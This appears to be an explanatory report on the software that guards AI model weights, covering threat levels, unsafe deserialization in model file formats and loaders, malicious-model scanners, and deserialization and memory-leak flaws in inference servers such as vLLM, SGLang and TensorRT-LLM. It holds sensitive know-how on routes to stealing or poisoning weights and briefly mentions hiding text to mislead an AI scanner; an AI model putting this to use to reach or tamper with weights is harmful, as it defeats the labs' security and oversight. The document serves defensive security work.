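# AI vulnerability discovery and the software that protects model weights

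## What are model weights, and what software guards them?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and they determine what it can do. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and give customers access to those models only over the internet. A lot of ordinary software sits between the weights and the outside world, from file formats and training frameworks to chip drivers and the programs that manage whole data centres. Software on that scale always contains mistakes, and some of them let attackers in.

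AI vulnerability discovery means using AI systems to find such mistakes. In May 2025, a single discovery was still news. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry task force on protecting weights, called it a milestone that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find one unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. AI systems now find flaws in large numbers. Labs can use them to repair the software around their weights, but government hackers can also use them to look for a way in.

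### What a thief would get

OpenAI has described weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*). At two bytes per weight, a common choice, a model with a trillion weights fills two terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, counts large file size as a help to defenders, because a very large copy is easier to notice on its way out. Compression reduces that advantage. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, in a format that uses about four bits per weight. At that size, the weights take up a little over 110 gigabytes and fit on a cheap portable drive.

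A thief who copies those gigabytes avoids nearly the whole cost of making the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. After the theft, the thief needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan of how its parts connect. RAND priced the computing in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

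A developer also loses its safeguards when its model's weights are stolen. A lab that serves its own model can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do neither with a stolen copy. Thiergart points out that the new owner can also remove the safety training. No one can recall the copy, either. RAND counted at least one permanent leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its day, and pointed to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

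### From training run to answer

A training run starts with nearly random weights, spread over many GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. A training framework, such as PyTorch, feeds the model text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this for weeks. When a model is too large for one chip, a library such as NVIDIA's Megatron splits the work among many.

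Beneath the framework, programs control a GPU through a driver, which for NVIDIA's chips is NVIDIA's own. The framework usually runs inside a container, such as a Docker container, which is a packaged program that shares its host's operating system but should stay isolated from it. A cluster manager such as Kubernetes assigns containers to machines. The software from file formats down to drivers and cluster managers makes up the machine learning (ML) stack.

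Machines fail during long training runs, so the framework periodically saves a copy of all the weights to disk, called a checkpoint. Safetensors is a common file format for arranging the numbers in a checkpoint. The checkpoint then goes to a storage system, such as Amazon's S3 or the lab's own disks, where encryption is routine. Even RAND's least demanding benchmark includes encryption on a best-effort basis.

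Encrypting the stored file protects the weights if someone steals the disk, but the lab has to decrypt them to run the model. To produce an answer, the chips multiply the user's input by the weights, layer after layer, and methods for doing this with encrypted numbers are far too slow for models of this size. So a program fetches the file, decrypts it, turns it back into program objects (a step called deserialization) and copies the weights into the GPU's memory. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a service loads its weights once at start-up, and the GPU then reads the same unchanged numbers on every pass through the model for as long as the service runs. Asad and Grunseid add that in ordinary use the weights also sit in readable form in the host computer's memory and on the links between chips. Anyone with enough control over the machine can read them, whether through its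 operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one computer among several customers) or physical access.

Chip makers address this with confidential computing, in which hardware blocks the machine's owner and operator from accessing a running program's memory. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a scheme in which a separate service releases the key to the encrypted model file only after the machine proves cryptographically which hardware and software it is running. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% when serving was well configured. They write that the weights remain encrypted even in GPU memory, whereas Jain and colleagues say that the hardware only controls access to that memory and leaves the weights in it unencrypted. Jain and colleagues are more specific about the mechanism, while Asad and Grunseid assumed the security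 guarantee held and tested only the effect on performance.

The program that answers requests must be able to use the weights in either case, so the dispute matters less to the software question than it seems. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code inside the protected machine among the things the scheme does not cover. That code is the inference server, such as the widely used vLLM, which loads a model's weights and uses them to answer requests. It is awkward to protect because it holds the weights and also processes text that strangers wrote.

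Jain and colleagues think weights are more exposed when a model is being served than when it is being trained. During training the weights keep changing and stay within a few tightly managed clusters, while a finished model sits unchanged on many machines, often in other companies' data centres. The point about changing weights applies less well to checkpoints, which are stable files once the framework writes them. Copies also exist outside training and serving. RAND lists five environments that need protection: training, research on trained models, the lab's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. According to Thiergart, copies were also still on researchers' laptops in 2025, though she expected labs to scale that back.

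### Imitation and tampering

Stealing a model's weights means obtaining the actual numbers. In distillation, a rival sends a model many queries through its public interface and trains a new model on the answers, which produces an imitation with different weights. In model extraction, an attacker tries to infer the original weights from the model's outputs. Distillation and extraction can both succeed when all the software works as intended, so fixing software flaws does little to prevent them. Limiting the number of queries and monitoring for suspicious ones helps more.

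An attacker can tamper with weights without taking a copy. SecurityWeek warned in 2024 that altered or "poisoned" weights can make a model's output wrong and, in extreme cases, dangerous. Thiergart expects sabotage to matter more as rival countries' models become equally good, since a state then gains little from stealing its competitor's model but may gain a lot from spoiling it. An intruder who can read a weights file may well be able to change it, so fixing one vulnerability can help prevent both theft and tampering. However, RAND's study doesn't cover tampering, so a high grade on its scales applies only to theft.

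### The vocabulary of flaws

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. A famous example is Heartbleed, a bug that let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory. It was in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts a large part of the internet's traffic. A disclosed flaw normally receives a CVE, its number in a public catalogue (Heartbleed's is CVE-2014-0160), and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. A score of 9 or more counts as critical, which often means a stranger can take control of the system. RAND counted almost 30,000 critical flaws in the decade before its study.

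The score is a rough guide. Heartbleed was rated 5.0, or medium, under the scoring rules used in 2014, although the memory it exposed could include a server's secret keys. A general score also doesn't reflect what an organisation keeps on the affected machine. For a lab, a medium-severity flaw in a program that has the weights in memory may be more urgent than a critical one in an office printer.

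A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. Security teams fear zero-days most because there is no update to install. Attackers reportedly exploited Heartbleed as a zero-day for months before its disclosure in 2014. RAND has a separate category for known but unpatched flaws, which someone has reported but the maker has not fixed or has only partly fixed. Other flaws have a working patch that the user never installed. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with such a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after the patch came out.

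Only a small share of the flaws in the catalogue are known to have been used in attacks. RAND, citing the crowdsourced database AttackerKB, reports that by January 2024 attackers had exploited at least 186 flaws from 2022. The true number may be higher, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Advisories also describe what a flaw makes possible. Among the worst consequences is remote code execution, which lets an outsider run their own program on someone else's machine. That program often starts with only the limited rights of the software it came in through. Privilege escalation means gaining greater rights, for instance by moving from an ordinary account to an administrator's. An intruder who has broken into a machine in a lab may still be far from reaching the weights, so the isolation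 between programs matters as much as the defenses that keep outsiders out.

Researchers who find a flaw mostly follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report it privately to the software's maker and publish only after the maker has had time to fix it. Users then learn what to update, but attackers also learn what to look for on machines that haven't been updated.

### RAND's two scales

How strong a lab's defences need to be depends on who might attack it. RAND therefore sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. Attackers in each class can do everything that attackers in the lower classes can.

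| Step | The attack (OC) | The defence (SL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited training spends several days and up to $1,000. | SL1 likely stops amateurs. |
| 2 | One capable professional spends several weeks and up to $10,000. | SL2 likely stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals. |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million, or an insider abuses the access they already have. | SL3 likely stops criminal syndicates and insiders. |
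| 4 | A hundred specialists spend a year and up to $10 million, with a state's resources behind them. | SL4 likely stops most standard operations by leading state hacking organisations. |
| 5 | A thousand specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, spend years and up to $1 billion. | SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. |

Insiders are on the same step as crime syndicates because RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment. The gap between OC4 and OC5 is wider than the labels suggest. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the few operations that such a state cares about most.

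RAND built the levels from interviews with some thirty experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed proposals. From SL3 upwards, RAND tells defenders to assume that the attacker may have zero-days. It asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one unknown flaw does not give an attacker full access. At SL4 the lab's security team must be able to find zero-days itself, and at SL5 it must search for them proactively.

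The scales are still in use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) discusses the five classes of attacker in the context of openly released models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level three of a five-level scale.

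### What outsiders can see of a lab's stack

Most of what the public knows about flaws in the ML stack concerns software that anyone can download. A frontier lab runs some of that software, along with products it buys and code it writes. OpenAI described part of this mix in 2024 in *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, a high-level account of its training supercomputers. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists the main components, including Kubernetes, which is open source; Azure Entra ID, a Microsoft product that checks who is logging in; and AccessManager, OpenAI's own tool for granting staff temporary access.

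The blogger elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon, Google and NVIDIA chips, and that each kind has its own security design. A flaw in NVIDIA's driver does not endanger a copy of the weights on a Google chip. But a thief can choose which copy to attack, so the blogger concludes that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them.

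Even when a lab uses an open-source program, it may not run the public version. Asad and Grunseid found that the standard release of SGLang, an open-source inference server, lost 35 to 39% of its throughput under confidential computing in one single-GPU set-up. Their own patches and a change of settings cut the loss to below 1%. A company that spends billions on chips has a strong reason to make such changes but little reason to publish them, and the flaws in its modified copy may differ from those in the public version.

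The public record of CVEs can therefore overstate or understate the flaws in a particular lab's software. The lab may never have run the affected program, or may have fixed it before the advisory came out. The record can also miss flaws in the lab's private code, because far fewer outsiders have examined that code and flaws there rarely get a CVE, since no outside users need the warning. The record is most informative about software that labs can't easily avoid. A serious flaw in NVIDIA's driver affects every lab with NVIDIA chips until the lab updates the driver, while a flaw in an open-source inference server affects only the labs that run it, and outsiders mostly do not know which labs those are.

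## How safe are model files and the training frameworks that load them?

A checkpoint could be a plain list of numbers, but researchers often also want to save the arrangement of the layers, custom code, or the exact point the training run had reached. Python, the main language of machine learning, has a module called pickle that can save almost any object, and PyTorch has long used it for model files. A pickle file works as a small program for rebuilding the saved object. A simple virtual machine inside Python carries out the file's instructions one at a time (Qin, Li and colleagues, *DITTO*, 2026). Most instructions do routine work such as creating a list, but others import code by name, call it, or alter an existing object.

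Whoever creates a pickle file can include code that runs on the computer of anyone who loads it, with that person's permissions, before the model is used. This danger, called unsafe deserialization, comes from pickle's design, so no patch could remove it without also removing most of what makes pickle useful. Python's documentation warns users not to load pickles they don't trust. Inference servers that pass pickled messages between their processes have the same problem.

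A safetensors file contains only a header, which lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything, so a malicious file can't include commands for the loader to run. GGUF, a popular format for running compressed models, also limits its contents to a fixed layout. Someone still has to supply the code that defines the model's architecture, though, and if that code comes from a stranger, loading the model can again run malicious code.

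Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that were created between July 2025 and June 2026. They found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%), including files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Checkpoints for NeMo, one of NVIDIA's training frameworks, are archives with a pickle-based file inside, so loading a stranger's NeMo checkpoint carries the same danger as loading a stranger's PyTorch file.

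### Why a data format can still run code

Many developers believe that a model file is safe if its format holds data instead of code. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested that belief in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They read the official documentation on saving and loading for the five most widely used frameworks in a 2022 survey (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost). They sorted each method by whether the file contains a whole model or only its weights, and by whether it stores code or a description. They did the same for five model hubs, which are sites and services for sharing models. Hugging Face was the only hub that documented scanning uploads.

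Two methods were advertised as restoring a whole model safely: the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular interface for building neural networks, and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. Both describe the model in JSON, a plain-text data format. The researchers studied the source code by hand and found six zero-days, three in each, that let a malicious file run code of its author's choosing. Before this work, the public catalogue listed no CVEs for Keras's newer file format and only one for Skops.

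JSON contains no executable code, but in these two formats it contains the names of pieces of code, which the loader looks up and runs. Safety therefore depends on how well the loader checks those names. A format that can describe more kinds of model needs a loader that can do more, which gives an attacker more to misuse. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a file format alone can't guarantee safety, but their evidence concerns formats that describe whole models, and they left safetensors for future work. A format that can't refer to code at all doesn't have the weakness they found. ONNX falls somewhere in between because it restricts models to a limited set of standard operations, which also makes it less flexible.

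The history of the Keras fixes shows how hard it is to make an expressive format safe. The first flaw, CVE-2025-1550, came from weak checks on which Python modules a model file could name. Keras 3.9 limited files to a list of trusted modules, mostly its own. The researchers then found that a file could misuse Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off (CVE-2025-9906), and the maintainers added more restrictions. A researcher at the security company JFrog independently reported a closely related flaw at about the same time. The third flaw was that safe mode had no effect on files in an older format and gave no warning (CVE-2025-9905). Keras fixed that in version 3.11.3. In two of the Skops flaws, the library ran something different from what it had checked. In the third, it silently switched to an unsafe loader. Skops versions 0.12.0 and 0.13.0 fixed these flaws.

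Google's security team, which handles reports for Keras, at first marked the third flaw as infeasible to fix and told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". The Keras maintainers disagreed and fixed it anyway. The fix closed a real hole, but the series of flaws as a whole supports Google's view. Each fix restricted what a model file could make Keras do, and the next flaw exploited something that was still allowed. More auditing would find such flaws sooner, but a numbers-only format would remove their cause.

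Names such as "safe mode" also affect how careful people are. The same study surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. With safe mode off, 83% worried that a Keras file might run arbitrary code. With it on, only 15% did, even though the feature has three serious flaws. The researchers recruited this small sample through social media and direct contact, so the exact percentages may not hold more widely, but the drop is very large.

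### Flaws in PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch probably matters more than Keras to a lab training large language models. Its safer setting for loading files, called weights-only, still reads pickle files but accepts only arrays of numbers and a few simple types. In April 2025, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) reported that a malicious file could allow remote code execution even with this setting on. The advisory credits Ji'an Zhou and notes that PyTorch's documentation had treated the setting as safe. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*, the flaw affected versions 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

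Another flaw in the same loader became public in January 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a malicious checkpoint that could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation in the CVE record at the end of that month.

A loader that blocks every suspicious instruction in a model file can still corrupt memory when it reads a malformed block of data. This can happen even with formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, because a program still has to read the header and work out where each block begins. The risk is smaller with safetensors because the format is simple and its core library is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors.

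### How far unsafe models spread

By April 2025, Protect AI, a security company that scans models on Hugging Face, had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied what happens to such models after they are flagged. They took 16,977 models from Protect AI's database and searched for their exact names in public code on GitHub. They also traced software packages, apps on Hugging Face, and new models made by training the flagged ones further.

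They found that 3,757 of the models, or 22%, appeared in at least one project, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 projects. The flagged models had also been used to build 419 other models and were referenced by 1,239 public apps. One sentiment classifier appeared in 449 projects, and only four of the 24 models built from it had moved to safetensors.

Nguyen and colleagues then examined how the code used these models. They converted 1,156 Python files into graphs that trace how data moves through a program, and searched the graphs for recurring patterns. None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from or whether someone had altered it. Any conditions in the code only determined which model to load or whether to download it again. In a narrower analysis, the researchers found 533 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its deserialization problem. In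 272 of them, the loading function had no safeguard, and in 261 the developer had omitted or disabled one. Some of the 261 may be safer than this suggests, because PyTorch turned its weights-only setting on by default in version 2.6.

These figures are better evidence of careless loading than of actual attacks. A mention in code does not prove that anyone ran the model, and the most frequently mentioned model was one of Hugging Face's own test files. Flagged files are not necessarily malicious either. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their collection of popular repositories that Hugging Face's pickle scan had labelled "unsafe", and found nothing malicious. Real attacks occur, but they seem to be rare. An earlier project, cited by Digregorio and colleagues, monitored Hugging Face for three months and found 91 malicious models.

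### How well scanners work

For their 2025 study, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded working examples of the six flaws they had found to Hugging Face, with the company's permission. They uploaded the files several weeks after the flaws had become public and did not disguise them. Hugging Face runs several scanners and displays the most severe verdict. It labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and never reached a verdict on a fourth. It labelled the other two "Safe" without inspecting them, because none of the scanners supported their format. It also labelled harmless Keras models with a custom layer "Unsafe".

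Older scanners mostly look for suspicious names, which produces many false alarms because the same Python function may help rebuild a model in one file and launch an attack in another. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, examines how a file uses each function. It uses the real framework to find the pickle instructions inside a file, then imitates Python's virtual machine without running anything risky. Where a real load would import or call code, DITTO records a placeholder and tracks what later depends on it. It discards the routine steps, which shortens the record by 89% on average, and uses a language model to classify the file from the rest as either rebuilding a model or doing something else.

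The researchers tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, it caught every malicious file and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones, at about four seconds per file. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes, but with OpenAI's much older GPT-4.1 nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, which were mostly crude demonstrations. An attacker might hide text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, which is weak evidence that it would resist a determined attacker. The benchmark probably overstates DITTO's accuracy somewhat, because much of it comes from files its designers had first used to study the failings of other scanners.

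*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026), by the Milan group behind the 2025 study, presents RE-MOAT, a system that loads a model in an isolated environment. It records the program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file, starting another program or contacting a network address. Loading a model normally involves few kinds of request, and these vary little between models. The researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and wrote a list of expected actions for each framework and phase of use. Each list has 4 to 21 entries, and RE-MOAT raises an alarm for any action that isn't on it.

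RE-MOAT's rules describe normal behaviour, so it can detect an attack without prior information about the flaw. The team finalised the rules before trying 31 attacks, based on eight published CVEs, a known misuse of TensorFlow, and a Keras weakness that was not yet public. RE-MOAT detected all of them. It also checked 77,974 real model files from Hugging Face as they loaded and flagged 23, or about one in 3,400. The researchers examined those 23 by hand and found that all were malicious. Some opened a connection that would let an outsider control the machine. The true share of malicious files could be higher, since nobody examined the files that passed.

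RE-MOAT's error rate depends on what counts as an attack. On a set of 334 files from earlier research, it made no errors under the team's own labels, but under the original labels it missed 21 of 80 malicious files (26%). Most of the 21 only printed a message. The team argues correctly that printing a message is harmless, but a file that can do so through pickle could as easily have done something worse. The team's labels are acceptable for a user who wants to catch actual damage, but a lab that wants to keep every file with unexpected code out of its cluster should prefer the original ones.

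The table gives results from both evaluations, with the rate of false alarms first in each pair and the rate of missed files second. A false alarm is a harmless file that the tool flagged or refused to load, and a missed file is a malicious one that it passed. PickleBall and PyTorch's weights-only setting are restricted loaders, which block forbidden instructions while a file loads.

| Tool | Qin and colleagues' 1,051 files | The 334 files, original labels |
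|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 0.7% / 0% | not tested |
| RE-MOAT | not tested | 0% / 26.2% |
| ModelScan | 4.9% / 8.4% | 6.3% / 8.8% |
| PickleScan | 28.7% / 0% | not tested |
| Fickling | 99.5% / 1.2% | 37.8% / 0% |
| PickleBall | not tested | 20.5% / 0% |
| PyTorch weights-only | not tested | 37.8% / 0% |

The rates in the first column exclude files that a tool failed to scan, which for ModelScan was about a fifth of them. Fickling's two false-alarm rates differ widely, presumably because the teams ran it in different modes. The weights-only figure is a harsh measure of that setting, which is designed to load only weights and therefore rejects whole-model files.

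DITTO and RE-MOAT have different limitations, so a careful lab could use both. DITTO handles only pickle files and covers only what happens during loading. RE-MOAT works with several formats and can also monitor a model while it answers requests, but it has no defence against a file that detects the monitoring and delays any malicious action until the monitoring ends. It also needs all the extra software that a model depends on, so the team had to exclude about 12% of the files it collected.

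### A lab that loads its own files

All four studies are about people who load models made by strangers. A frontier lab's most valuable checkpoints come from its own training runs, and an outsider would have to break into the lab's systems before planting a malicious file among them. Flaws in model loading are therefore a less likely way into a lab than one might infer from the numbers above.

Flaws in how training frameworks load model files could help an intruder who is already inside, or an employee with limited access. If a training job loads checkpoints with pickle, anyone who can alter a checkpoint can run code with the job's rights, which may include access to the weights. Storing checkpoints in a numbers-only format prevents this. Signing each file cryptographically also helps, because the loader can then reject altered files. Nguyen and colleagues found no such checks in the public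 code they studied, but that is weak evidence about private training systems.

Researchers bring outside files into their clusters when they download open models to compare with their own, test new methods on, or fine-tune. The risk from the weights files themselves is shrinking because most popular repositories no longer contain pickle files, and a lab can convert the remaining ones to a safer format on an isolated machine. The code that comes with a model is harder to avoid because new architectures often need custom code from the model's repository. Nguyen and colleagues found 48 places where developers had explicitly allowed such code to run.

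Datasets and software packages carry risks that a safer model format does not address. The three-month search of Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models also found several malicious dataset scripts. Nguyen and colleagues note that Hugging Face's library for loading datasets skips checksums by default to save time, so it may not detect altered files. They also describe an attack on the software package for YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, in which attackers inserted cryptocurrency-mining code into the package itself. The code ran before any model had loaded, so using only safetensors would not have protected a lab against it.

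The damage from such an attack depends on what else the machine can access. Digregorio and colleagues' 2026 study lists seven Keras CVEs from 2024 and 2025. Five allowed the full range of attacks the team simulated, while the other two allowed only narrower actions, such as reading or writing certain files. Even reading files could be serious on a machine with access to a frontier model's weights.

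Old software prolongs all of these risks. After Keras 3.9 was released with the framework's first important security fix, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases. Researchers have good reason to keep old versions, since an experiment may not run the same way after an update. A lab can require current versions for its main training runs, but enforcing that across hundreds of small research projects is harder. The safest arrangement is to open outside files only on machines that can't reach the lab's own weights. This is awkward for some research, because comparing an outside model directly with the lab's own is easiest when both are on the same cluster.

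## What flaws have been found in inference servers?

A lab can open an untrusted model file on a machine that holds nothing valuable, but it has to process customers' requests on machines with the weights in memory. A flaw in how the inference server handles those requests therefore exposes a machine that holds the weights to attack.

Researchers have found serious flaws in how inference servers load models, check keys, decode images and video, and pass messages between processes. A server starts by loading a model, often straight from a public repository. When a request arrives, the server checks the sender's key, splits the text into tokens, and converts any images or video into numbers. It groups the request with others to keep the GPUs busy, runs the model repeatedly to produce the answer, and sends back each token as it is generated. A large model needs several GPUs, often in several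 machines, so the server usually consists of many processes that send each other messages.

Much of the public record concerns four programs. vLLM and SGLang are open-source projects. NVIDIA makes Triton, which serves many kinds of AI model, and TensorRT-LLM, which is built to run language models quickly on NVIDIA's chips. This software changes fast. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* lists 584 changes from 270 contributors, 76 of them new. Any of those changes can open a new path for outside data, so a security review of an inference server soon goes out of date.

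### ShadowMQ

In 2024, researchers at the security company Oligo found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models, received pickled messages through the messaging library ZeroMQ without checking who had sent them. Loading a pickle can run code, so anyone who could reach that channel over a network could take control of the server. Meta fixed the flaw after Oligo reported it. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes how Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and Modular's inference server, Max Server.

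The same flaw appeared in several servers partly because developers copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Lumelsky doesn't report any copying in Meta's or NVIDIA's code, so their developers may have made the same mistake independently. The mistake was easy to make because ZeroMQ's Python library has a convenient function for receiving pickled objects and, according to Lumelsky, documentation rarely warns about such functions. He adds that AI coding tools tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe, but he gives no measurements.

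The projects repaired the flaw in different ways:

| Software | CVE | Date of repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | Meta replaced pickle with JSON. |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | The maintainers made a newer engine, without the flaw, the default. |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | NVIDIA added a cryptographic check on each message. |
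| Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | Modular replaced pickle with msgpack, a format for plain data. |

One unsafe design became four CVEs because the catalogue numbers each product's flaw separately. In November 2025 Lumelsky listed no CVE for SGLang's copy of the design and judged SGLang's repairs incomplete. A CVE count is therefore a poor measure of how many separate mistakes developers have made, and it can miss known flaws.

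Meta's fix became public seven months before vLLM and NVIDIA made theirs. During that time, anyone who understood the first flaw could have looked for the same pattern elsewhere, as Oligo did. Finding copies of a known flaw takes less insight than finding the original and is mostly a matter of searching, so when software shares this much code, whoever searches first has an advantage.

It is hard to tell how many servers were in danger. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ channels open to the public internet, and some clearly belonged to working inference servers. But ZeroMQ has many other uses, so most may have had nothing to do with AI. Oligo also sells a product that detects this kind of attack, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. The flaws are not in doubt, since four developers fixed them and Oligo recorded demonstrations against two of the products.

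### The same mistake in newer code

Inference servers still used pickle after ShadowMQ. In March 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described three more pickle flaws in SGLang. CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 each let an attacker run code remotely without logging in, but only if the operator has turned on a particular optional feature and the attacker can reach an internal channel of the server. The third, CVE-2026-3989, is in a script that developers use to replay crash records, and few attackers would be in a position to exploit it. SGLang 0.5.10 fixed all three.

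INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the SGLang flaw 9.8 in severity and lists versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 as affected. Earlier versions are not listed, so the flaw probably came from a new feature rather than from the file SGLang had adapted from vLLM. In July 2026 CERT/CC reported another flaw of the same kind, bringing to six the number of SGLang pickle flaws it had described or cited that year. By then the maintainers had started moving from pickle to msgpack.

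TensorRT-LLM has a similar history. NVIDIA's 2025 fix checked where messages came from, whereas Meta and Modular stopped using pickle for messages. In 2026 NVIDIA disclosed at least five more deserialization flaws in TensorRT-LLM. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24142* (2026) and MITRE's *CVE-2026-24163* (2026) describe two disclosed in May, both in versions before 1.2. In its *Security Bulletin* (2026) for TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA told users to install version 1.2.1.

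Three more flaws followed in July. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24220* (2026), a copy of the official record, describes another case of unauthorised ZeroMQ messages, in a component for generating images. It affects versions up to 1.3.0 rc11 ("rc" marks a release candidate, a test version before the finished one). Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24233* (2026) concerns a restricted loader for model weights, the same kind of safeguard that failed in PyTorch, and covers versions up to 1.3.0 rc14. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-47472* (2026) records a flaw in the messages between TensorRT-LLM's own processes, which affects versions up to 1.3.0 rc16.

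All three July flaws require existing access to the machine, so they are less urgent than SGLang's. NVD's *CVE-2026-47472* describes an attacker working under the same user account as the server. Such an attacker can probably read the weights anyway, so this flaw would give a thief very little, despite its severity score of 7.8. The flaw in the weights loader is more worrying for a lab because, according to its record, an attacker needs no special rights on the machine to exploit it.

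CERT/CC recommends keeping untrusted users off a server's internal channels, which would block most network attacks of the ShadowMQ type. This doesn't help when the dangerous data comes through the public interface. In CVE-2025-62164, a flaw from 2025, vLLM unsafely deserialized data that users sent to that interface. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* warns that anyone with access to it could crash the server and might be able to run code on it. The flaw affected versions 0.10.2 and 0.11.0, and version 0.11.1 fixed it. A lab that sells access to a model has to give customers this interface, so it depends on the code behind it being secure.

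### Images and video

Early language models accepted only text, which is simple for a server to process. Many current models also accept pictures, video and sound, which the server must decode before the model can use them. Media formats are complicated, and programmers usually write decoders in fast languages such as C and C++, where a small mistake can make the decoder read or overwrite the wrong part of memory when it opens a malformed file.

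CVE-2026-22778, a flaw in vLLM, is a good example of what an advisory contains. NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, received it on 2 February 2026. In a few sentences, the entry names the component (the part of vLLM that accepts images), the affected versions (0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1), the mistake, the worst consequence, and the version that contains the fix. The mistake was that when vLLM could not read an image, its error message could include an address from the server's memory. Operating systems load programs at unpredictable addresses to make memory errors harder to exploit, and a leaked address weakens that protection. The worst consequence is remote code execution, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives the severity as 9.8.

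The leak alone doesn't let anyone run code, and the score of 9.8 reflects a worst case that depends on other conditions. According to the advisory in GitLab's database, servers that don't offer a video model are not affected. An operator could therefore run a listed version and still be safe from the worst outcome.

The version number can also mislead in the other direction. Red Hat, which sells business software based on open-source projects, includes vLLM in several products, and NVD lists some of these as affected. Red Hat was still adding fixes to the record on 29 June, nearly five months after the flaw became public. Customers who got vLLM through one of these products had to wait for Red Hat's update, even though vLLM's own fix had been available since at least February.

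vLLM's repair also turned out to be incomplete. The maintainers had added a function that removes memory addresses from error messages before they reach the user, but the function protects only the parts of the program that call it. Debian's *CVE-2026-54236* lists several that did not, including the code for requests in Anthropic's format and for live speech. Someone who installed 0.14.1 and considered the matter closed could have gone on leaking addresses until 0.23.1rc0, which fixed the rest. OSV's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) dates the second advisory to 22 June and gives it a severity of only 5.3. The two advisories describe the same kind of leak, but the second score covers only the leak, while the first covers what it might lead to.

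Repairs often fall short in this way. The person who fixes a flaw usually starts from the reported example, and the same mistake may exist in places the report didn't mention or in features that developers add later. A careful audit after a fix would check every path by which an error message can leave the server. This task is well defined, though tedious for a person.

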